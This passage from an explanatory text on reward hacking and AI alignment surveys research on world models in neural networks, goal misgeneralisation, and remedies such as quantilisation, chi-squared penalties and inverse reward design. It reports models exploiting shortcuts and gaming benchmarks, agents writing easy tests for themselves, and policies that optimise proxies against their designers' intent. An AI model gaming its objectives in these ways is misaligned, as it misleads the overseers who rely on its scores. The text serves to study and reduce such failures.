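Other researchers offer the model a shortcut but leave honest success possible. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with several steps and shortcuts such as skipping a required check. The share of attempts in which a model exploited a shortcut ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate depended strongly on how developers trained the model after its initial training on text.

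More recent figures come from the security company Gray Swan, whose Frontier Hazard Tracker includes 25 scenarios for this behaviour. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports these rates:

| Model | Developer | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

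The range is far wider than in Thaman's benchmark, but the models and tasks are different, so the difference doesn't show that gaming has become more common. A single failure in 25 attempts would be 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated attempts or partial scores. Repetition makes the rate for these scenarios more precise, but 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations an agent might meet.

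GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate shows that a very capable model won't necessarily game this kind of test often, even though the more capable models cheated more on the impossible benchmarks. It doesn't show how the model would behave on different tests. Gray Swan's tracker could also become a target, since a developer who trained a model on similar scenarios might lower its rate there more than elsewhere.

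## Does a high score show that the system understands the task?

A system can earn a high score legitimately and still have learned very little about its task. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns, in which two players drop discs until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, every column still has room in more than 99% of possible positions. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, would therefore score almost perfectly on a test of whether its moves are legal.

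People disagree about what understanding is, but researchers can test at least three things that the word might mean:

- *Robustness* is behaving correctly when conditions change. A pass shows that the system's method doesn't depend on whatever the testers changed, though some other change may still break it. A failure doesn't reveal which part of the method went wrong.
- *Representation* is having something inside the system that matches the structure of the domain, such as a map in a system that gives directions. Researchers look for it in a network's internal activity. They can find only what they know to look for, and the system may not use what they find.
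- *Transfer* is using that representation in new tasks. Somebody who knows a city can give directions and also judge which of two stations is nearer. A pass is strong evidence, but only for the tasks that the researchers tried, and a failure may be due to the way they taught the new task.

KataGo's misjudgement of rings of stones is a failure of robustness. The best evidence on representation comes from a simpler board game.

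### A board inside a language model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves in 20 million games. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. The games consisted of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn.

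Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the team trained another copy without the games that began with one of the opening moves, which make up a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The team then looked for the board inside the network. After each layer, the network's activity is a list of 512 numbers, x. A *probe* is a small classifier, trained separately, that tries to predict some fact from these numbers. The simplest kind is linear, which means that it adds up the numbers with different weights, W, and converts the totals into probabilities:

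p = softmax(Wx)

The probes of Othello-GPT estimated the probability that a given square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while a slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so the probe wasn't computing the board state by itself.

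Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for colour can't account for that change. A linear probe trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was 99.6% accurate.

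They also showed that the network uses this board. They changed one disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the network's activity, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

But the board explains only part of how the network plays. In the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has simpler methods for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still worked late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler methods.

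Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found the same thing in other language models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

Researchers have also found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes trained on the network's activity accurately predicted the values of many concepts. Many of these became predictable during the same period of training in which AlphaZero's knowledge of openings grew fastest. This is weaker evidence than the Othello edits, because a network may contain a concept without using it to choose moves.

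Probes for human concepts also miss any concept that humans have no name for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. The researchers extracted some new concepts from the network and tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them from example positions.

### Taxi routes with no map behind them

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. They turned taxi journeys into lists of directions, each giving the start and destination, followed by moves such as "north" or "south-west". They then trained models to predict the next move, some on the shortest routes and others on random ones.

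The models did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next moves were legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from that model's activity 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the models treated the same situation in the same way. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 on this test and the random-route model scored 0.50. They also tested whether the models could tell different situations apart by finding the continuations that are legal in one but not the other. The random-route model found nearly all of them, while the shortest-route model found only 20%.

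To test whether this mattered in practice, the team forced the model to take detours. At each step, there was some chance that a random legal move would replace the model's move, and the model had to continue from there. The table shows how often the whole route was valid.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
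| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route model's training data included almost no taxis off the best route, so it had no practice at recovering. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their tests to Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well, but a version trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as they forced it off its preferred moves. Expert examples cover fewer situations than random ones, so they are a poor way to learn the rules.

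The team also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-route model's map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then took correct routes and added random mistakes at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's real street map, so they concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional mistakes.

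### A good map, badly used

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by looking inside the random-route model. They got a pattern for each intersection by averaging the model's activity there and subtracting the overall average. They could then recognise the taxi's position from the activity at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They could also recover the next intersection after a given move in 89% of cases.

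The model uses these patterns to choose its moves. In one test, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. The model then chose the move that would have reached the destination from that intersection in 93% of 200 trials, and it never chose that move without the edit.

The model still gives wrong routes because it sometimes confuses the taxi's intersection with another one. It has to fit more than 4,500 intersection patterns into 1,600 numbers, so the patterns overlap. Late in a long journey, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for a different one can become stronger. The model then suggests a turn that exists at that other intersection but not at the taxi's real position. Positions this late in a journey and this far from the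 destination made up 0.1% of training positions but 5.4% of those in the researchers' version of the map-drawing test. Vafa and colleagues' check with random mistakes doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model that has confused two intersections may make several related mistakes in a row.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, success on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and a score for how consistently the system treated the same situation rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but much of the failure remained.

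The reply doesn't hold for the shortest-route model, because only 12.7% of its intersections passed the same 90% test. That model found the shortest route 97% of the time without having a good map. The model that did have a good map had learned from aimless wandering. Anyone choosing between the two by the quality of their ordinary routes would have picked the wrong one for a city with roadworks.

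### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

The taxi tests concern robustness and representation. To test transfer, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other problems:

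F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and r is the distance between them. The team trained a model with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with about 10,000 systems, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on the model's predicted forces in five separate samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One formula was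 the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and didn't involve distance.

A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities did yield Newton's law in all five samples, so the test could be passed with the right information. But the comparison somewhat favours that method, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path in these simulations and the model couldn't have inferred it. The team partly compensated by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. In the test on our solar system, they had also rescaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter, and the model still did badly.

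Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the data were presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. Predicting position linearly from its codes gave an R² of at most 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud.

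Liu and colleagues instead gave their model exact coordinates and added some noise during training to stop errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the model could see, then probed it for the force and the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

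With a long history, the model fits an ellipse and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions it can't do that, so it has to work out the force. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × force per unit of mass

The force is the only part of this sum that is hard to compute, so a model that predicts well from two positions almost has to compute it. The result shows that a language model's architecture can represent the force. It is weaker evidence that such a model would learn Newton's law on its own, because the researchers chose the restriction already knowing the law's form. They also relied on probes, which test what a model represents, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested transfer.

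The models with longer histories predicted orbits more accurately. Training a model to predict the next position therefore leads it to Kepler's method if it can see enough of the past, and a developer who kept the model with the smallest errors would discard the one that computes forces. Prediction accuracy is a proxy for scientific understanding, but in this case optimising for accuracy leads away from understanding.

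### Does Othello-GPT's board transfer?

Vafa and colleagues also tested transfer with Othello, with mixed results. They made 100 small datasets in which every board position had a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on each. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On this measure, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a language model already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained model was also worse at giving different labels to different positions. It tended to give the same label to positions with the same legal next moves, which were all that its original training had required it to predict.

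Training on Othello helped a great deal on more natural tasks. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs on the board, the trained model was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model that started from scratch. The trained model also did better on two tasks about where the discs were. Random labels are a severe test, since hardly any real task assigns arbitrary values to positions. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board therefore seems useful for some new tasks, even though the network doesn't use it every time it learns something new.

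Grouping positions by their legal moves may not indicate a poor representation. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model has an accurate map and also uses similar patterns to represent intersections with the same available turns. This limits the damage when the model mistakes one intersection for another, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the real one.

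### The right reward and the wrong goal

A system can also handle new conditions skilfully while pursuing something its designers didn't want. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin, the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

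The designers meant to reward the agent for reaching the coin, and the reward did exactly that. But on the training levels the coin was at the end of the level, so any policy would have earned the same return if the reward had been for reaching the end. The rewards on those levels could not show which goal was intended, however long the agent trained. The agent happened to learn to reach the end, which was presumably easier because the end is always to the right. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which is a failure of learning rather than a specification gap.

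A success rate alone can hide the problem. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent picked up coins that were in its way and ran past the others, so its small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

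More varied training fixes this case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. This small amount of variety was enough to separate the two goals, but the designers had to know which goals to separate.

Goal misgeneralisation is closely related to *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but not elsewhere. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields might learn to recognise grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Both problems happen because several rules fit the training data equally well and nothing in training favours the intended one. The cow detector gives a wrong answer, but the CoinRun agent still moves skilfully towards the wrong place, so a test of skill alone would not reveal its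 error.

### Learning new games in 2026

The most demanding recent test of robustness is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

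The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that it can go on using them. The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons:

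| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra was the same model in both columns, so its lower scores can't mean that it couldn't work out the rules. More likely, it lost track of what it had already worked out, much as the taxi model had a good map but lost track of its position on it. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered.

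An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compress its history. Comparing models fairly therefore requires using the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

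Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, so blind trial and error is unlikely to explain its results. The random Connect Four program could pass a test of legal moves without any record of the game, but a program like it would not solve an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person.

Astra also wrote down representations that anyone can read without a probe, and these provide some evidence. Its notes used its own compact code for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. In a separate set-up where it could write software, it built models of individual games, including a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

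ARC Prize says that Astra's results don't show that it is an artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The results also come from observing Astra's behaviour, whereas the probing experiments looked inside networks trained for a single game, city or set of orbits. Astra's readable notes may leave out whatever determines its moves. Researchers could test this by altering a note and seeing whether the next move changes to match, much as they did with Othello-GPT's internal state. That would be harder in the runs where Astra scored highest, because part of what it carried forward was hidden even from ARC Prize.

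## What can designers do to narrow the gap?

Designers can rarely write a perfect objective, but they can revise an imperfect one as they go or change how a system uses it. They can make the system search less hard, keep it near behaviour they already trust, or have it treat the written objective as a clue to what they want. Each remedy depends on something the designers may not have, such as a safe set of actions to start from.

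### Searching less hard

Designers can limit a search by stopping training before the true return falls, or by *quantilisation*, which leaves the final choice partly to chance. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser needs a base distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks those actions by the proxy objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution.

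The quantiliser therefore picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, and c(a) is the harm it does, which can't be negative, then

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the base level, even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. Suppose one in a million of the orders human traders place would crash the market, and those orders score highest on the proxy. A maximiser would place one every time, while a 0.01-quantiliser would place one once in 10,000 orders. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the proxy.

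The limit is only as good as the base distribution:

| Harmful actions in the base distribution | Highest chance of harm, q = 0.1 | Highest chance of harm, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 100% |

If 1% of the actions in the base distribution are harmful and they score highest, a 0.01-quantiliser takes only harmful actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, but leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from.

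According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilisers also do badly in repeated games. One reason may be that the limit on how much they can raise a risk multiplies with each step. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps, each of which the base distribution takes once in 1,000 times. The base distribution then causes the disaster once in a billion attempts. A system that quantilises separately at each step, with q = 0.01, can make each bad step up to 100 times as likely. It could therefore take each one 10% of the time and cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts, a million times as often as the base distribution.

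Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared quantilisers with pure optimisers and with imitation of human players in three simple games. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned. The optimiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers got a higher true reward than the optimiser in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only with q = 0.01. In a pinball game, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey points out that a real quantiliser learns from a sample of human play and only approximates the ideal one. Designers who already have good demonstrations may therefore gain little by adding a proxy.

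Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. It makes any answer at most n times more likely, so best-of-100 has the same ceiling on expected harm as a 0.01-quantiliser. This is the form of limited search that developers use in practice. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n and similar methods are common in the later training of leading language models. The ceiling offers little protection when n is in the thousands, or when the language model already gives harmful answers often.

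A softer version picks one of the n answers at random, giving higher-scoring answers better odds. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this method and defines a "hacking threshold", beyond which stronger selection stops helping. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that control robots from images and written instructions. Without selection, the model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Choosing softly among 75 candidates raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points at good settings, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. The improvement is modest, and no single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of error.

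In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind doesn't expect weaker optimisation to be worth the lost performance, because it restricts good plans as much as bad ones. DeepMind is more favourable to *myopic* training, which limits how far ahead the system has a reason to plan. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and later writes the code that must pass them. Ordinary training can reward it for writing easy tests. Myopic training removes that incentive because it never adjusts how the agent writes tests based on what happens when it writes the code. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can prevent such multi-step hacks in language-model agents if an overseer's approval guides each step. The overseer then has to recognise a good first step without seeing its later results.

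### Staying where the proxy works

A proxy usually looks reasonable because it correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount outside those states and actions. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

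In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is short journeys, and the proxy is a high average speed. When everyone drives normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy trained on the proxy parks cars on the slip roads, so the motorway traffic moves quickly while everyone behind the parked cars waits indefinitely.

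Laidlaw and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's. Scale the visit frequencies so that they add up to 1, and write η for the new policy and η₀ for the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence* between them is

χ² = Σ η(s, a) × (η(s, a) / η₀(s, a) − 1)

Now measure each policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

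true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

as long as the new policy never goes anywhere the base policy never goes. To see why, split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward, with weight r, and an unrelated part, with weight √(1 − r²). Moving away from the base policy can raise the average of the unrelated part by at most √χ². The formula subtracts that worst case from the proxy gain and attributes the rest to the true reward.

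Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r = 0.8 under the old policy, and the new policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If the χ² divergence between the two policies is 2, the true gain is at least 0.19 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the old one.

Unlike the χ² penalty, the usual KL penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities of actions. It also reacts much less strongly when rare situations become common. Suppose the base policy reaches some situation once in a million steps and the new policy reaches it once in 100. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but χ² is about 100. In the earlier example of a policy that very rarely gives an answer the judge greatly overrates, χ² rises from about 1,000 to 100,000 while the KL divergence shrinks almost to zero.

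The penalty also applies to the states a policy visits, because small changes in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee improvement on the true objective.

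They tested both penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
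| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The benefit was largest in glucose control, where the KL penalty on actions left the patient no better off than the base policy did. Most of that benefit came from penalising visits, since a KL penalty on visits scored −48.9, nearly as well as the χ² penalty. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the states visited did best. The choice of χ² mattered more on the tomato grid.

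The RLHF result is weak evidence. A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states to drift into, so a penalty on visits is the same as a penalty on actions, and the experiment compares only χ² with KL. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The experiment also used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. In all five settings, the researchers report the best penalty strength for each method, which they could identify only because they had the true reward.

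Designers who don't have the true reward must guess r. They also have to train an extra network to estimate the divergence between visits, whereas the KL penalty on actions is easy to compute. This probably helps explain why Laidlaw and colleagues still called the KL penalty the industry standard. They expect the difference to matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where early actions affect later situations.

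Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that Laidlaw and colleagues' method still relies on one proxy. They train a policy to do well under the worst of all the rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. In their experiments, this gave better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in every environment. Because their method optimises worst-case return, the more useful finding is that its average return was also higher, and varied less, over a wide range of correlations.

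Huang and colleagues applied a χ² penalty to language models without retraining them. Their algorithm generates many answers and accepts or rejects each at random, with capped odds that depend on its score. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new algorithm's accuracy levelled off. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-n, but uses a single reward model instead of an ensemble.

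No method of this kind can make up for a base model that rarely gives good answers. If the base model gives the ideal answer 1% of the time, and the reward model's typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, Huang and colleagues' theorem implies that no way of choosing among the base model's answers can guarantee a loss below 0.25.

### Treating the objective as evidence

The methods described so far take the written reward literally and limit how far the system can follow it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

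"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward and tests it on maps of grass and dirt. Later the robot comes to lava, which she never considered. If it optimises her reward exactly as written, it may drive into the lava.

Inverse reward design assumes that the engineer probably chose a reward that works well on her own test maps:

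P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces on those maps, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Her maps contain no lava, so V is the same whether lava is deadly or harmless, and the written reward provides no evidence either way. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or 10. Crossing one square might save four steps worth 1 point each, but it could lose 10 points. The robot plans for the worst plausible case, so it goes around.

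In the experiments, robots that planned in this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier labelled some of the lava as target. The robots using the method did worse because labels made it harder than raw readings did to infer which rewards the designer might have meant.

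The caution has a drawback, since the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The calculation requires solving planning problems, which takes a lot of computation in a complicated world. And the robot can infer the true reward only if something close to it is among the rewards it considers.

A system could also ask the person what they want. An *assistance game* extends this idea to continuing interaction between a person and an assistant. Both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the assistant has to learn from what the person does. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), Fern and colleagues introduced such games in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, under other names. Most early experiments had about ten or fewer possible reward settings. *AssistanceZero* applies the method to a building task similar to *Minecraft*, with around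 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. That is a large advance, but it still falls far short of the range of things people ask of a chatbot.

The main objection to both methods is that they need a model of the human, and that model is usually fixed too. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the system already knows which rewards the designer could have chosen and what behaviour she expected from each.

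If the robot is wrong about what the engineer considered, her silence can make it confident without good reason that something is safe. Suppose it starts with a 50% estimate that lava is harmful. If it knows that she never thought about lava, her silence leaves the estimate unchanged. If it wrongly assumes that she would have mentioned harmful lava 90% of the time and would never have mentioned harmless lava, her silence lowers the estimate to 9%.

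Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they used one simple model of the designer's errors, and that real designers make systematic mistakes. The approach can still be useful, because a rough model of how people forget things may be easier to get right than a complete list of what they want. But a strong search can exploit errors in that model just as it exploits errors in a reward.

### Revising the objective

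*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a proxy leaves out something people value, and when regularly revising the proxy can help. In its model, several valued attributes compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, and a system that takes equally from the two neglected attributes, the results are:

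| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves matters, because revenue and engagement were very low. It then keeps optimising until the users are worse off than at the start.

In this example the damage stops when the neglected attributes reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a neglected attribute can get bad enough, fully optimising any such proxy pushes true utility below any given level. The theorem requires that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each attribute brings steadily less benefit for the resources it uses. The theorem also assumes that the system optimises the proxy completely,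 which a weak system may never do.

Regular revisions alone don't remove the danger. A system that might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny rise in revenue can do unlimited damage before the next revision, so the only safe decision is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which reduces a neglected attribute only when that frees resources for the proxy.

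The people in charge must also choose the right attributes for the proxy each time, which means the most sensitive ones. An attribute's *sensitivity* is how much true utility rises per unit of resources spent on it. As long as the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes, a small efficient gain on the proxy is also a gain in true utility. At the start of the example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement, which the proxy covers, and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, which it omits. Midway through, all four sensitivities are 0.1, so a gain on the proxy is no longer guaranteed to be a true gain, and someone has to stop the system.

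Revisions therefore restore progress if they come often enough for the speed of the system:

speed of change × time between revisions ≤ distance over which the proxy stays reliable

A system that changes the world ten times as fast needs its objective revised ten times as often, and it must not interfere with the revisions. The most demanding condition is that people must know which attributes matter most at each moment. The designers in the example left out well-being because it is hard to measure, yet they would have to notice its decline in time. That may still be easier than writing a complete objective in advance, since they need only compare small changes from the present state.

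A system that could hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out would avoid the problem, because any gain on the proxy would then be a real improvement. But designers would need a way to protect attributes they haven't listed.

### Why a patch invites a new search

Revision is already normal practice, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell observe. Developers correct a faulty reward, add tests or collect new comparisons, then train again. But each new version stays unchanged during the next round of training, and the system searches for high scores under it as it did under the last one.

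Suppose that 100 bad options score higher than the best honest option. Each time the designers find that the search has returned a bad option, they correct that option's score. If each correction affects only one option, the first 99 only change which bad option the search returns, and it returns the best honest option after the hundredth.

Patching narrows the gap much faster when one correction fixes many related errors, as redefining the brick-stacking reward might. How many errors a correction fixes depends on what the system learns from it. KataGo, for example, remained vulnerable to new attacks after training on known ones.

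Patching also removes obvious faults faster than subtle ones. Suppose testers catch and fix 90% of the obvious faults in each round but only 10% of the subtle ones. After two rounds, 1% of the obvious faults remain and 81% of the subtle ones. The system will look much better to the people who patched it than it really is. Designers can guard against this by keeping a separate check that misses different kinds of faults, and never using it for training or for choosing patches. They have to use it sparingly, because every decision based on its results makes it part of what the system is optimised against.

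## Is the gap a general limit of current learning methods?

All of these remedies leave part of the gap open, and some researchers think that no remedy could close it completely. They give different reasons, which people often run together:

- No formal objective can capture everything that people want.
- No finite amount of training produces a system that fully meets its objective.
- Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, fails to produce some kind of concept that people have and the task needs.

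Evidence for one of these claims is rarely evidence for another. KataGo's objective was almost exactly right, so its trouble with rings of stones is no evidence about whether people can write down what they want. DeepMind's robot arm flipped the brick because of a mistake in the reward, and a learner with perfect concepts might have done the same. Only the claim about concepts is specific to current methods. Limits on what people can write down, or on what anyone can learn from finite data, would also apply to future methods.

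### Why training is never perfect

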